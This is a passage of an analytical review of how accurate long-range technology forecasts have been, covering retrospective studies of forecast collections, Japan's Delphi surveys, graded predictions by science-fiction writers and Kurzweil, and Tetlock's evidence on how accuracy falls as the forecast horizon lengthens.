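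The firm then enlarged the collection to 1,055 checked forecasts from 300 documents. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasts that used numeric trends or short horizons again did better, and six of the eight methods beat random guessing.

Carie Mullins, who had worked on both studies, did a third for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covered only horizons of ten years or more. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen, including Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report for RAND and *The Year 2000*. Eight were too vague to use. Researchers established what had happened for 435 of the rest, usually from at least two sources. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule. Only 128 of the 435 were about technology,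 and 37% of those succeeded. The others covered population (41% succeeded), the economy (a little under 20%), energy, the environment and natural resources.

Mullins dropped twelve forecasts with very large errors from the statistical tests, which left 423. The table shows how the main methods performed. Its last column gives the share of predicted events that had happened by the time of the study, whether or not they happened near the forecast date.

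| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert panels | 58 | 17% | 33% |

These figures reflect differences between documents at least as much as differences between methods. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND report. The qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report, and half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts came from another. NASA may have done well because it used trends, because space engineers knew their subject, or because NASA was paying for much of what it forecast.

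About one in six of the RAND forecasts succeeded. (Mullins lists 11 successes out of 61 but gives a rate of 16.4%, which would be ten.) Vague wording accounts for some of the failures. One forecast had soldiers using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, which sounds like the bazooka of 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts, since RAND's panels were unlikely to predict something that already existed. The same problem affects the twelve forecasts that Mullins dropped, five of which have an event recorded as happening before the forecast was made.

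The 30% rule is also a strict test for the RAND panels, because their dates were only even-odds estimates. Their dates for 90% confidence were much later, so the panels themselves expected many events to happen after the 30% window had closed. Even so, only a third of the events had happened at all by 2018, which is a poor result for forecasts that mostly concerned the twentieth century.

*The Year 2000* did better, with 12 successes out of 32. Mullins's selection also included forecasts about population and the labour force, so this isn't a second grading of Albright's hundred innovations.

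Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which excludes technologies that forecasters expected by, say, 1990 and that still don't exist. Those forecasts were too early, so including them would make the forecasters look more optimistic.

### How often would a guess succeed?

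A success rate of 35% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would succeed under the same rule. Suppose an event is certain to happen within a period *k* times as long as the forecast's horizon, and is equally likely to happen at any point in that period. The 30% rule accepts a range of dates 60% as long as the horizon, so a guess has a 0.6/*k* chance of success, which is 30% if *k* is 2, 20% if it is 3 and 12% if it is 5. The 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts is therefore worse than chance if *k* is 3 but better if *k* is 5. The forecasts themselves don't determine which value of *k* is right.

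Mullins used a fixed period of 59 years, made up of the longest horizon in the trimmed sample (36 years) and the largest remaining error (23 years). For a horizon of *t* years, the chance of success is then

(1 + 0.6*t*)/59,

where the 1 stands for the forecast year itself. This gives 12% at ten years and 32% at thirty. Averaged over every horizon from 1 to 36 years, it gives the 21% that Mullins used as the success rate of an uninformed guess.

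But no forecast in the sample had a horizon under ten years, and averaging from 10 to 36 years raises the figure to 25%. The formula also assumes that every event eventually happens, whereas only 236 of the 423 had happened. Multiplying 25% by 236/423 lowers it to 14%. The expert panels' 17% is worse than guessing if guessing scores 21% or 25%, but better if it scores 14%.

The test Mullins used doesn't support the main conclusion, that all methods are more accurate than uninformed guesses. Mullins tested whether each method's success rate was significantly *below* the 21% expected from guessing, found that none was, and concluded that all of them beat guessing. But a small sample can fail to show that a method is worse than guessing even if it is no better, and the expert panels' rate was below 21%. With the twelve dropped forecasts put back, the panels succeeded 15% of the time, which is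 significantly worse than 21% by the usual standard. The two trend methods and the models clearly beat guessing, even if guessing is assumed to succeed 25% of the time. Gaming and scenarios beat 21% but not clearly 25%.

The choice of baseline also affects how forecasts at different horizons compare. Mullins found almost the same success rate for ten-year forecasts (34%) as for those of more than twenty years (37%). By the formula above, the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guesses would, while the longest ones did little better than the 32% expected from guessing at thirty years.

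Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was not convinced by its null model (the calculation of how well random forecasts would do) or by the one Fye and colleagues used. The original forecasters had not chosen from a fixed set of answers, so both teams had to invent a period in which each event might have happened.

A small study that Kott and Perconti describe avoids this difficulty. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next thirty years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and thirteen or more about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence of skill at forecasting thirty years ahead, though mental health care is quite different from engineering.

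### Counting any arrival as a success

The highest accuracy scores come from graders who ignored how close the predicted date was. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, gathered forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an Army project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They excluded naval, nuclear, chemical and biological technology and anything too vague to grade, and merged similar statements, which left 81 forecasts.

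Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, each grading only forecasts on subjects they knew. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or started using one, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving special weight to those who knew the field best.

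The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts (81%) scored at least one half. Kott and Perconti also count 72 forecasts (89%) as correct in the sense that they pointed to promising research that was still going on. A forecast can meet this standard even if the technology never works, as long as the research is still funded.

Their main rule is lenient too. A forecast for 2020 counts as a success even if the system appeared in 2001, although it would usually fail under the 30% rule. The collection also includes forecasts that contradict each other. The novel has an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon says that no such guns will be available on ground or air platforms, so one of them was almost bound to be right. Kott and Perconti did not look for important technologies that all five sources had missed. They acknowledge that this is a serious gap, since an unexpected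 weapon can harm an army as much as the failure of a promised one to arrive.

Japan has by far the largest record of this kind. Its government has surveyed experts by the Delphi method roughly every five years since 1971, asking about developments over the next thirty years. The first five surveys had between 644 and 1,149 topics each, and expert panels later judged that about 70% of the topics had come true fully or in part (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The panels did not compare predicted dates with actual dates, because the actual dates were often hard to determine.

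Much of that 70% is partial success. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports results about twenty years after each survey. The share of topics that had fully come true fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the share that had partly come true rose from 36% to 58%. The choice of which topics to grade may also have raised the first survey's score. NISTEP, the government institute now responsible for the surveys, graded 530 of that survey's 644 topics and apparently included those with later forecast dates only if they had already come true.

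The institute's latest evaluation, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers searched press releases and news reports for evidence, asked a network of experts about the unclear cases, and had specialists review the results. About 70% of the topics had again fully or partly come true.

A separate review found much lower accuracy in transport. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues, 2026) checked 167 transport topics from the same three surveys. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* puts average accuracy at no more than 25%, with the lowest accuracy in aviation and rail. The low figure is plausible because transport was already one of the weaker fields in Yokoo's account,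 but some of the gap may come from differences in grading.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, eleven years or more ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, ten years or more ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
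| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Yokoo | Japan's first five surveys | Full or partial arrival at any date before grading | About 70% |

The grading rule can explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%, but not the gap between Fye and colleagues' result and Mullins's. The same firm, using the same 30% rule, found 14% of one set of long-range technology forecasts accurate and 37% of another, so the choice of documents can more than double the result.

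### Which patterns recur?

Forecasts about information technology do better than forecasts about physical technology in almost every collection. Albright found that about 80% of the information technology forecasts were accurate, compared with less than half of the physical technology forecasts. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, whether half-true forecasts are counted as successes (p = 0.004) or as failures (p = 0.035). In Japan, information and communication topics had a high rate of full success, while transport and energy had low rates.

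The pattern is fairly firm because it holds across different countries, decades, graders and rules. Its cause is less certain. Albright's explanation fits the hindcasts of cost data, in which accuracy depended mainly on how steady a technology's record was. But forecasters may also have made safer predictions about computers than about weapons, and nobody can check this without a baseline for each field. Fye and colleagues also found that computer forecasts did better, but their more accurate group included autonomous and robotic technologies. Robots are partly physical machines, so the difference in accuracy may not be between information technologies and physical ones.

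The evidence that quantitative methods beat opinion is weaker than it seems, because the three studies that found this in these collections came from one firm, and almost all the "expert opinion" forecasts in Mullins's study came from RAND in 1964. Forecasters can also use trends only where someone has kept records, and questions with such records are probably easier to forecast. The best independent support is a test by Meng and colleagues, in which models forecast energy costs better than experts did. Kott and Perconti, however, gave high scores to forecasts based on individual judgement, including a novelist's.

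Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's figures don't support this. Only a third of the events forecast by expert panels had happened, the lowest share for any method, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from quantitative trends.

Expert panels also have trouble with sudden breakthroughs and with problems that stay hard. In Japan's sixth survey, the experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015, but Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, just after they had answered the questionnaire. Yokoo blames the method's use of the median, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority. In successive surveys, the expected date for a way to stop cancer from spreading has kept moving back, most recently to 2023, with general use in 2032. Other forecasts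 failed because better technology made the predicted one unnecessary. In the fifth survey, for example, experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, in almost every country by 2004.

### Muehlhauser's seven reasons for learning little

Muehlhauser reviewed studies like these for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that he had learned little from them about how far to trust long-range forecasts. He gives seven reasons. Most are problems that people making new forecasts could avoid, but it is usually too late to fix them in old forecasts.

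1. **Vague wording.** A 1964 forecast had "a central data storage facility with wide access" coming into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. New forecasts can be more precise, but writing them takes skill and time.
2. **Missing facts.** A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. A forecaster can name the data source in advance, along with a substitute in case the statistics change.
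3. **No stated confidence.** In 1977 forecasters expected the average American car to do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. They gave a range but no probability that the figure would fall inside it. New forecasters can simply add one. For old forecasts, some researchers have tried to infer probabilities from words such as "likely", a method that Muehlhauser wants to see tested further.
4. **No baseline.** "Pervasive business use of computers" was among Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts, but it may have seemed obvious to any well-informed person in 1967. A poll at the time would have settled this, and new studies can include one. Where old data exist, researchers can still compare a forecast with a simple extension of the trend.
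5. **Weak incentives.** Kahn and Wiener risked little by forecasting months of human hibernation. Their book brought Kahn fame at once, and Albright's grades came 35 years later. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people or funders behind even the best-known exercises had ever checked their forecasts. Organisers can set a date for grading, use a proper scoring rule and have several teams compete on the same questions.
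6. **Unclear causes.** A 1975 forecast said that NASA's tracking and data relay satellites would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000. Even if graders mark it correct, they can't tell whether the credit belongs to the method, the forecasters' expertise or the choice of an easy question. Researchers could find out by assigning forecasters to methods at random, but only in a new experiment.
7. **Doubtful relevance.** A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 extended a long series of data. Success with such a question says little about events that have never happened, which some of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts concern. Its staff also write their forecasts quickly and often imprecisely, though many have had training in calibration that earlier forecasters probably lacked. An organisation can deal with this only by grading its own forecasts.

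Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these problems, but the results available to Muehlhauser mostly covered horizons of five years or less. He thought the ideal study would test several methods on many kinds of long-range questions, with everything fixed in advance. If such a study had begun when he wrote, its first ten-year results would arrive in 2029.

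## How accurate have individual futurists been?

Grading one person's predictions lets a reader compare them with the forecaster's reasoning and see which habits went with success. It doesn't solve the problems that Muehlhauser found in large collections of predictions, and there is still no baseline. Two people published long assessments of this kind in 2022 and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

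### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that people are too bad at predicting the distant future for such an idea to deserve much weight. He tested that reply in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), using predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein that he had asked Arb Research to grade. He found the three by searching online for the "Big Three" of science fiction. They had thought a lot about technology, but they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for accurate predictions. The choice may still favour good forecasters, since books whose imagined futures soon look silly are probably less likely to become classics.

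Arb examined only the authors' nonfiction. In about eight weeks, its researchers gathered 475 files covering roughly a third of it, searched them for predictions by software and by hand, and worked with contractors to sort the predictions into right, wrong, and a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also rated how difficult each prediction had been at the time, from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions did not specify a date, so the researchers usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky used only predictions with horizons of at least thirty years. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases and near misses.

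| Author | All predictions | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 | Difficult, technology only, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, though he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke scored about as well, but many of his successes were predictions that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein did badly. His successes included the prediction that nobody would travel through time, and he predicted both that the common cold would still have no cure and that medicine would conquer it.

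Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". He would also accept "mediocre", but he did not take the record as a warning against trying to predict the long-run future. He acknowledges that this is a judgement call, because nobody has a benchmark for how many such predictions a sensible person should get right.

The scores for difficult predictions need some caution. Asimov and Clarke got 42% and 45% of their easier predictions right, and did better on their difficult ones. That may reflect skill, but the graders judged difficulty knowing how each prediction had turned out, and a success tends to look more prescient in hindsight than a failure. Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, though, because the graders also rated 16 of Heinlein's failed predictions as difficult.

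Karnofsky thinks that present forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the three writers' forecasts. As far as he can tell, the writers were mostly guessing off the cuff, and they gave no probabilities and few reasons. The AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours, and their authors have generally trained in calibration. Even if the AI forecasts were no better than Asimov's, he would take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century.

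Effort may matter less than he assumes, since only a third of the events that RAND's painstaking Delphi panels predicted had happened by 2018. This suggests that a careful procedure can produce forecasts no more accurate than a novelist's guesses, though it doesn't show that Asimov was the better forecaster, because the two sets of predictions covered different subjects.

### Luu's professional futurists

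Dan Luu, a programmer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose results he already knew. He graded their predictions as written, and a prediction with several parts counted as correct only if every part was true. He counted near misses as misses and left out statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong.

None of the futurists on Luu's list did well. Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. Patrick Dixon, who wrote *Futurewise* (1998), had the best score, 10%. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions that anyone could check yet, and Luu found none that were correct. Most of John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to score.

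Luu also assessed people he remembered as good predictors, to have some successes to compare with these failures. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions about computing. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders gave no firm dates in their memos from the 1990s, but Luu found their predictions about the internet uncannily accurate, including their fear that the web browser would become more important than any operating system.

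Luu thinks Yegge and the Microsoft leaders did well because they knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. Yegge thought readers had scored him too generously. Caplan instead waited for someone to make a rash claim and then bet against it. This method wins bets, but it can't predict a major change until the change is nearly certain. He was also lucky at least once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left a month after the deadline.

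The futurists, by contrast, tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject, with what Luu calls a "cocktail party" understanding of the details. Kurzweil's idea was that progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu says it was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper and concluded that homes would have very many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

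The comparison is only suggestive, because Luu, as he admits, picked the second group for having succeeded. Yegge was also mostly looking five to ten years ahead. Luu replies that the futurists' short-range predictions were nowhere near 50% accurate either. The difference in horizon is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the comparison is still biased by whom Luu remembered.

Luu thinks people with deep knowledge may be able to make accurate long-range predictions, and that some of the better predictors he reviewed saw further than the three-to-five-year limit suggested by Philip Tetlock's research. He objects to trusting forecasts made by methods that have failed before. Hardly anyone now making predictions for 10 to 50 years ahead has a record at that range, so readers have to judge the method. In his view, the AI forecasts that Karnofsky relies on use much the same method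 as the futurists did, with probabilities added at the end.

His main example is *Biological Anchors*. The report's probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computation gets after 2025. Luu says the report's estimate of this price fall came "out of thin air" from someone who was not an expert on computer chips. The range is less damning than it sounds, because its extremes assume no improvement and free computation. The hardware estimate has also matched later data better than the software estimate has, though those data can't yet show how much further prices will fall. Luu was right that one poorly known number could make the forecast badly wrong. But he suspected Karnofsky of rounding his evidence in favour of early AI, whereas the software error had made the forecast too late.

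Luu accuses Karnofsky of the same rounding in the study of the science-fiction writers, because the percentages leave out near misses. If every ambiguous case and near miss counts as a failure, Asimov's score drops from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. These are the lowest scores this objection can justify, and they are still far above Dixon's 10%. Luu accepts that the writers did better, but says he would have excluded or marked wrong many of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting.

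### How a reading changes a grade

In *Profiles of the Future*, which Arb's grading sheet dates to 1960, Clarke wrote that people "may one day" have machines that assemble solid objects "from the atoms upwards". The graders labelled this "3D printing" and marked it right. Luu would have left it out because of the word "may". A strict grader could mark it wrong, since ordinary 3D printers don't place individual atoms.

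The same book predicts that surgeons will operate by radio link on patients a world away. The graders marked this wrong, with the note "Rare and dodgy". Even rare operations show that surgeons can do this, so the prediction is right if read as a claim about feasibility. But Clarke also expected every hospital to be able to call on the best specialists in this way, which supports the graders' verdict. Neither prediction had a date, and the graders assigned 1997 to both.

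Readers disputed several of the grades given to Heinlein's predictions. In 1949 he predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The graders first marked this right, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader who thought it was clearly wrong pointed out that no central computer flies the planes. The same reader wanted Heinlein to get credit for saying that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, since Sputnik flew in 1957. The graders refused because the preceding passage describes an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein evidently meant travel for ordinary people.

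A prediction's grade also depends on the year it is graded. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that AI would by then be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". In 2022 the graders called this ambiguous, "Not right but not totally wrong". They marked as wrong a prediction in the same book that computers would program computers and thousands of programmers would have to retrain. AI systems now write a great deal of software. A grader in 2026 would probably be kinder to the first prediction and would have to accept at least half of the second, although both came true later than 2019.

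### Kurzweil's score, from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil is the best test case because several groups have graded his predictions, mostly those in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He made the first count himself, telling a blogger in January 2010 that 102 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 were correct or "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions rather than 108, and marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His well-known 86% figure combines the correct and essentially correct predictions.

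Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He defends this by pointing to his bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, he will lose the bet, but he thinks his vision will still have been right, because his critics expect it to take centuries or never happen.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the book's claims about 2009 into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions about 2019.

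| Graders | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | 86% (correct or essentially correct) | 2% (a further 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second group | 105 about 2019 | About 24% | About 66% |
| Luu | 59, mostly about 2019 | 7% | 93% |

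Luu's 7% doesn't directly contradict Kurzweil's 86%, because they graded different lists of predictions. Luu's list came from Wikipedia, which draws on more than one book and has more predictions for 2019 than for 2009. In Armstrong's two exercises, the predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, so some of the gap probably comes from the dates.

Much of the remaining difference between assessments comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He marked this essentially correct because an iPod nano was not much larger than a credit card and people wore it on their clothes. Luu marked a similar entry wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing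 and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets.

Kurzweil's claim about three-dimensional chips is harder to defend. He predicted that they would be in common use by 2009, and in 2010 he insisted that they were. John Rennie's *IEEE Spectrum* article cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach only about 6% of the chip market outside memory by 2015. Rennie's broader complaint is that a prediction becomes trivial if it is read loosely enough. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he only meant that people would carry small devices such as smartphones, many already did when he said it.

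The way a grader divides the text also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scores one out of two, but he would score zero if the sentence were counted as a single prediction. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator" who was very poor at assessing himself. When readers asked what score to expect by chance, he said there was no decent way to work it out.

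Luu objects to Armstrong's figures because they add up individual ratings instead of giving each prediction one grade. When he averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019, only three came out closer to "true" than to "weakly true". He therefore puts the share of true predictions at perhaps 3%, compared with the 12% that Karnofsky had used. But averaging pulls grades towards the middle of the scale. By the same method, only 32 predictions (30%) come out as false, although 52% of the individual ratings were "false". If each prediction instead gets its most common rating, 14 of the 105 (13%) are true, which is close to Karnofsky's 12%.

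Luu also points out that volunteers skipped some predictions. This matters little for the 2019 set, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every prediction. It matters more for the 2009 set, which by Luu's count received only 506 ratings, or about three per prediction.

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions came true later. He expected telephones that translate speech to be in common use by 2009. A commenter on Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that translation apps and live captions had become usable only in the previous few years, and that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. Kurzweil also expected computers to be making their own art and music by 2019, which Luu marked wrong in 2022. Image and music generators spread widely soon afterwards. Under the 30% rule used for the large collections, a prediction made in 1999 for 2019 counts as correct if it comes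 true by 2025, so the art and music prediction would pass. The telephone prediction would still fail, because its deadline was 2012.

Other predictions are still wrong. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon in computer chips, and people are still allowed to drive themselves on motorways. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. The score will almost certainly rise, but that will be weak evidence of skill, because most of the predictions concern things that stay true once they have happened. Grading them later can therefore turn failures into successes but rarely the reverse.

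Kurzweil's vaguest successes and boldest failures also shouldn't count equally. Luu notes that most of the predictions he marked right were dull, such as continued economic growth. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, which Luu marked wrong because both halves had to be true. But neural networks had become the main method in AI by then, which few people expected in 1999. A grading system that gives no credit for this leaves out what is probably Kurzweil's most useful prediction about computing.

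### Feasibility, dates and uses

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser (2014) described his impressions after tracking down many old predictions. His impression was that educated opinion at any given time greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. He thought futurists judged feasibility far better than this, as long as they respected known physics, but were often too optimistic about dates. He also thought they showed little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects or which working inventions would sell. He hoped somebody would write a PhD thesis on the subject.

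The grades that Arb gave eight years later support part of it. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein together got 110 of 216 predictions right (51%) when the predictions were only about what technology could do, but 61 of 173 (35%) when they also involved the economy or culture. Each of the three did worse on the second kind. For example, Clarke's 1986 book has everyday passengers flying at twice the speed of sound in 2019. Concorde had carried passengers at that speed since 1976, so it was clearly feasible, but airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and nothing has replaced it.

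One reply to Muehlhauser gives a longer history of the same mistake. People first proposed airships in the late seventeenth century, and a prototype flew in the mid-nineteenth. In between, writers imagined airships capturing cities and sinking navies. They correctly predicted that people would build airships but were almost entirely wrong about what airships would do, because that depended on details such as the strength of the frame and wind drag.

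Kurzweil's record fits the point about dates, especially for software. The evidence on feasibility is weaker, because a claim that something is possible has no deadline, so later events can confirm it but seldom refute it. For technologies that nobody has yet built or ruled out, Muehlhauser looked at whether educated opinion was moving towards the futurists' view. He gave human-level AI as an example, since few intellectuals in 1955 thought it feasible and many more did by 2014. Growing agreement is some evidence that a technology is feasible, but much weaker evidence than a working machine.

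People can also easily overestimate futurists' foresight by remembering only their successes. When another reader complained that futurists had failed to predict home computers and the web, someone cited a 1946 Murray Leinster story about networked home computers with something like a search engine. But magazines printed so much science fiction that some story was likely to resemble almost any later invention.

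The Microsoft memos are the main evidence here against the last part of Muehlhauser's impression, because Gates and his colleagues foresaw which technology would matter commercially. But they were writing about their own industry and changes that had already begun. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about AI up to 2026 also looked only a few years ahead, so neither case shows that anyone can predict which products will succeed thirty years from now.

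## Does accuracy fall as the horizon lengthens?

Forecasters usually earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but people often take those records as a reason to trust their forecasts about the next few decades. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a biological catastrophe over the next century to those of specialists. Superforecasters are people with top records in scored, mostly short-range forecasting tournaments. One of the paper's three reasons is "scant" evidence from track records, mainly a survey in which superforecasters gave better ranges than academics for the effects of development programmes after two to nine years.

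The value of such a record for long-range questions depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and there is little data on this. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found very few public sources of forecasts with horizons longer than a year, let alone ten. Most of the evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, for which he began collecting forecasts in the 1980s.

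### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's study, Expert Political Judgment, covered about 60 countries. Each expert answered questions about four of them, two inside and two outside their own field. For example, experts judged whether the largest party in the legislature would keep its position after the next two elections, and whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Most questions offered three possible futures, and the experts gave a probability for each.

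The forecasts had horizons of 1 to 25 years. When Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. So he could only compare "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" ones, mostly of three to five years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out".

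Muehlhauser gives the figures in the notes to his 2019 post for Open Philanthropy, and says the decline was smaller than he had assumed when he first heard this claim. The percentages in the table are conversions of Tetlock's scores.

| Forecasts | Calibration score (lower is better) | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score (higher is better) | Variation in outcomes predicted |
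|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in their own field, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts in their own field, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Outside their own field, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Outside their own field, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

When the horizon lengthened from one or two years to three to five, experts forecasting in their own field lost about a fifth of their discrimination, and those forecasting outside it lost about a tenth. Guessing would give a discrimination score of zero. Calibration barely changed. The experts predicted rather little even at the shorter horizon, and only slightly less at the longer one.

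This doesn't show that they could forecast twenty years ahead. If the horizons are taken as 1.5 and 4 years, a straight line through the two discrimination scores for experts in their own field reaches zero at about 13 years. For those outside their field, it reaches zero at about 30 years. But two points can't show the shape of the decline, and there is no good reason to think it is linear.

### The Good Judgment Project

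Much of the fame of superforecasters comes from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Most of its forecasts had horizons of one to six months, so its results aren't direct evidence of how well anyone forecasts ten years ahead.

Muehlhauser thinks an unpublished report from the project's fourth year adds a little evidence. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it. Superforecasters were also about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy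 falling "fairly slowly" at longer horizons.

Commenters on his post objected that the slope depends on which questions the organisers asked. Some of the rise in accuracy near the closing date may also come from the form of the questions. For example, an earthquake might have a 50% chance of striking a region within a year, with equal risk every day. If none has struck after eleven months, the chance for the remaining month is under 6%, so the forecaster can be much more confident without having become better at predicting earthquakes.

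Horizon length alone also does not explain the two projects' results well. Ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were near chance at one year, but people answering outside their own field in the earlier study were still above chance at three to five years. The differences in questions and measures probably matter more here than the extra years.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

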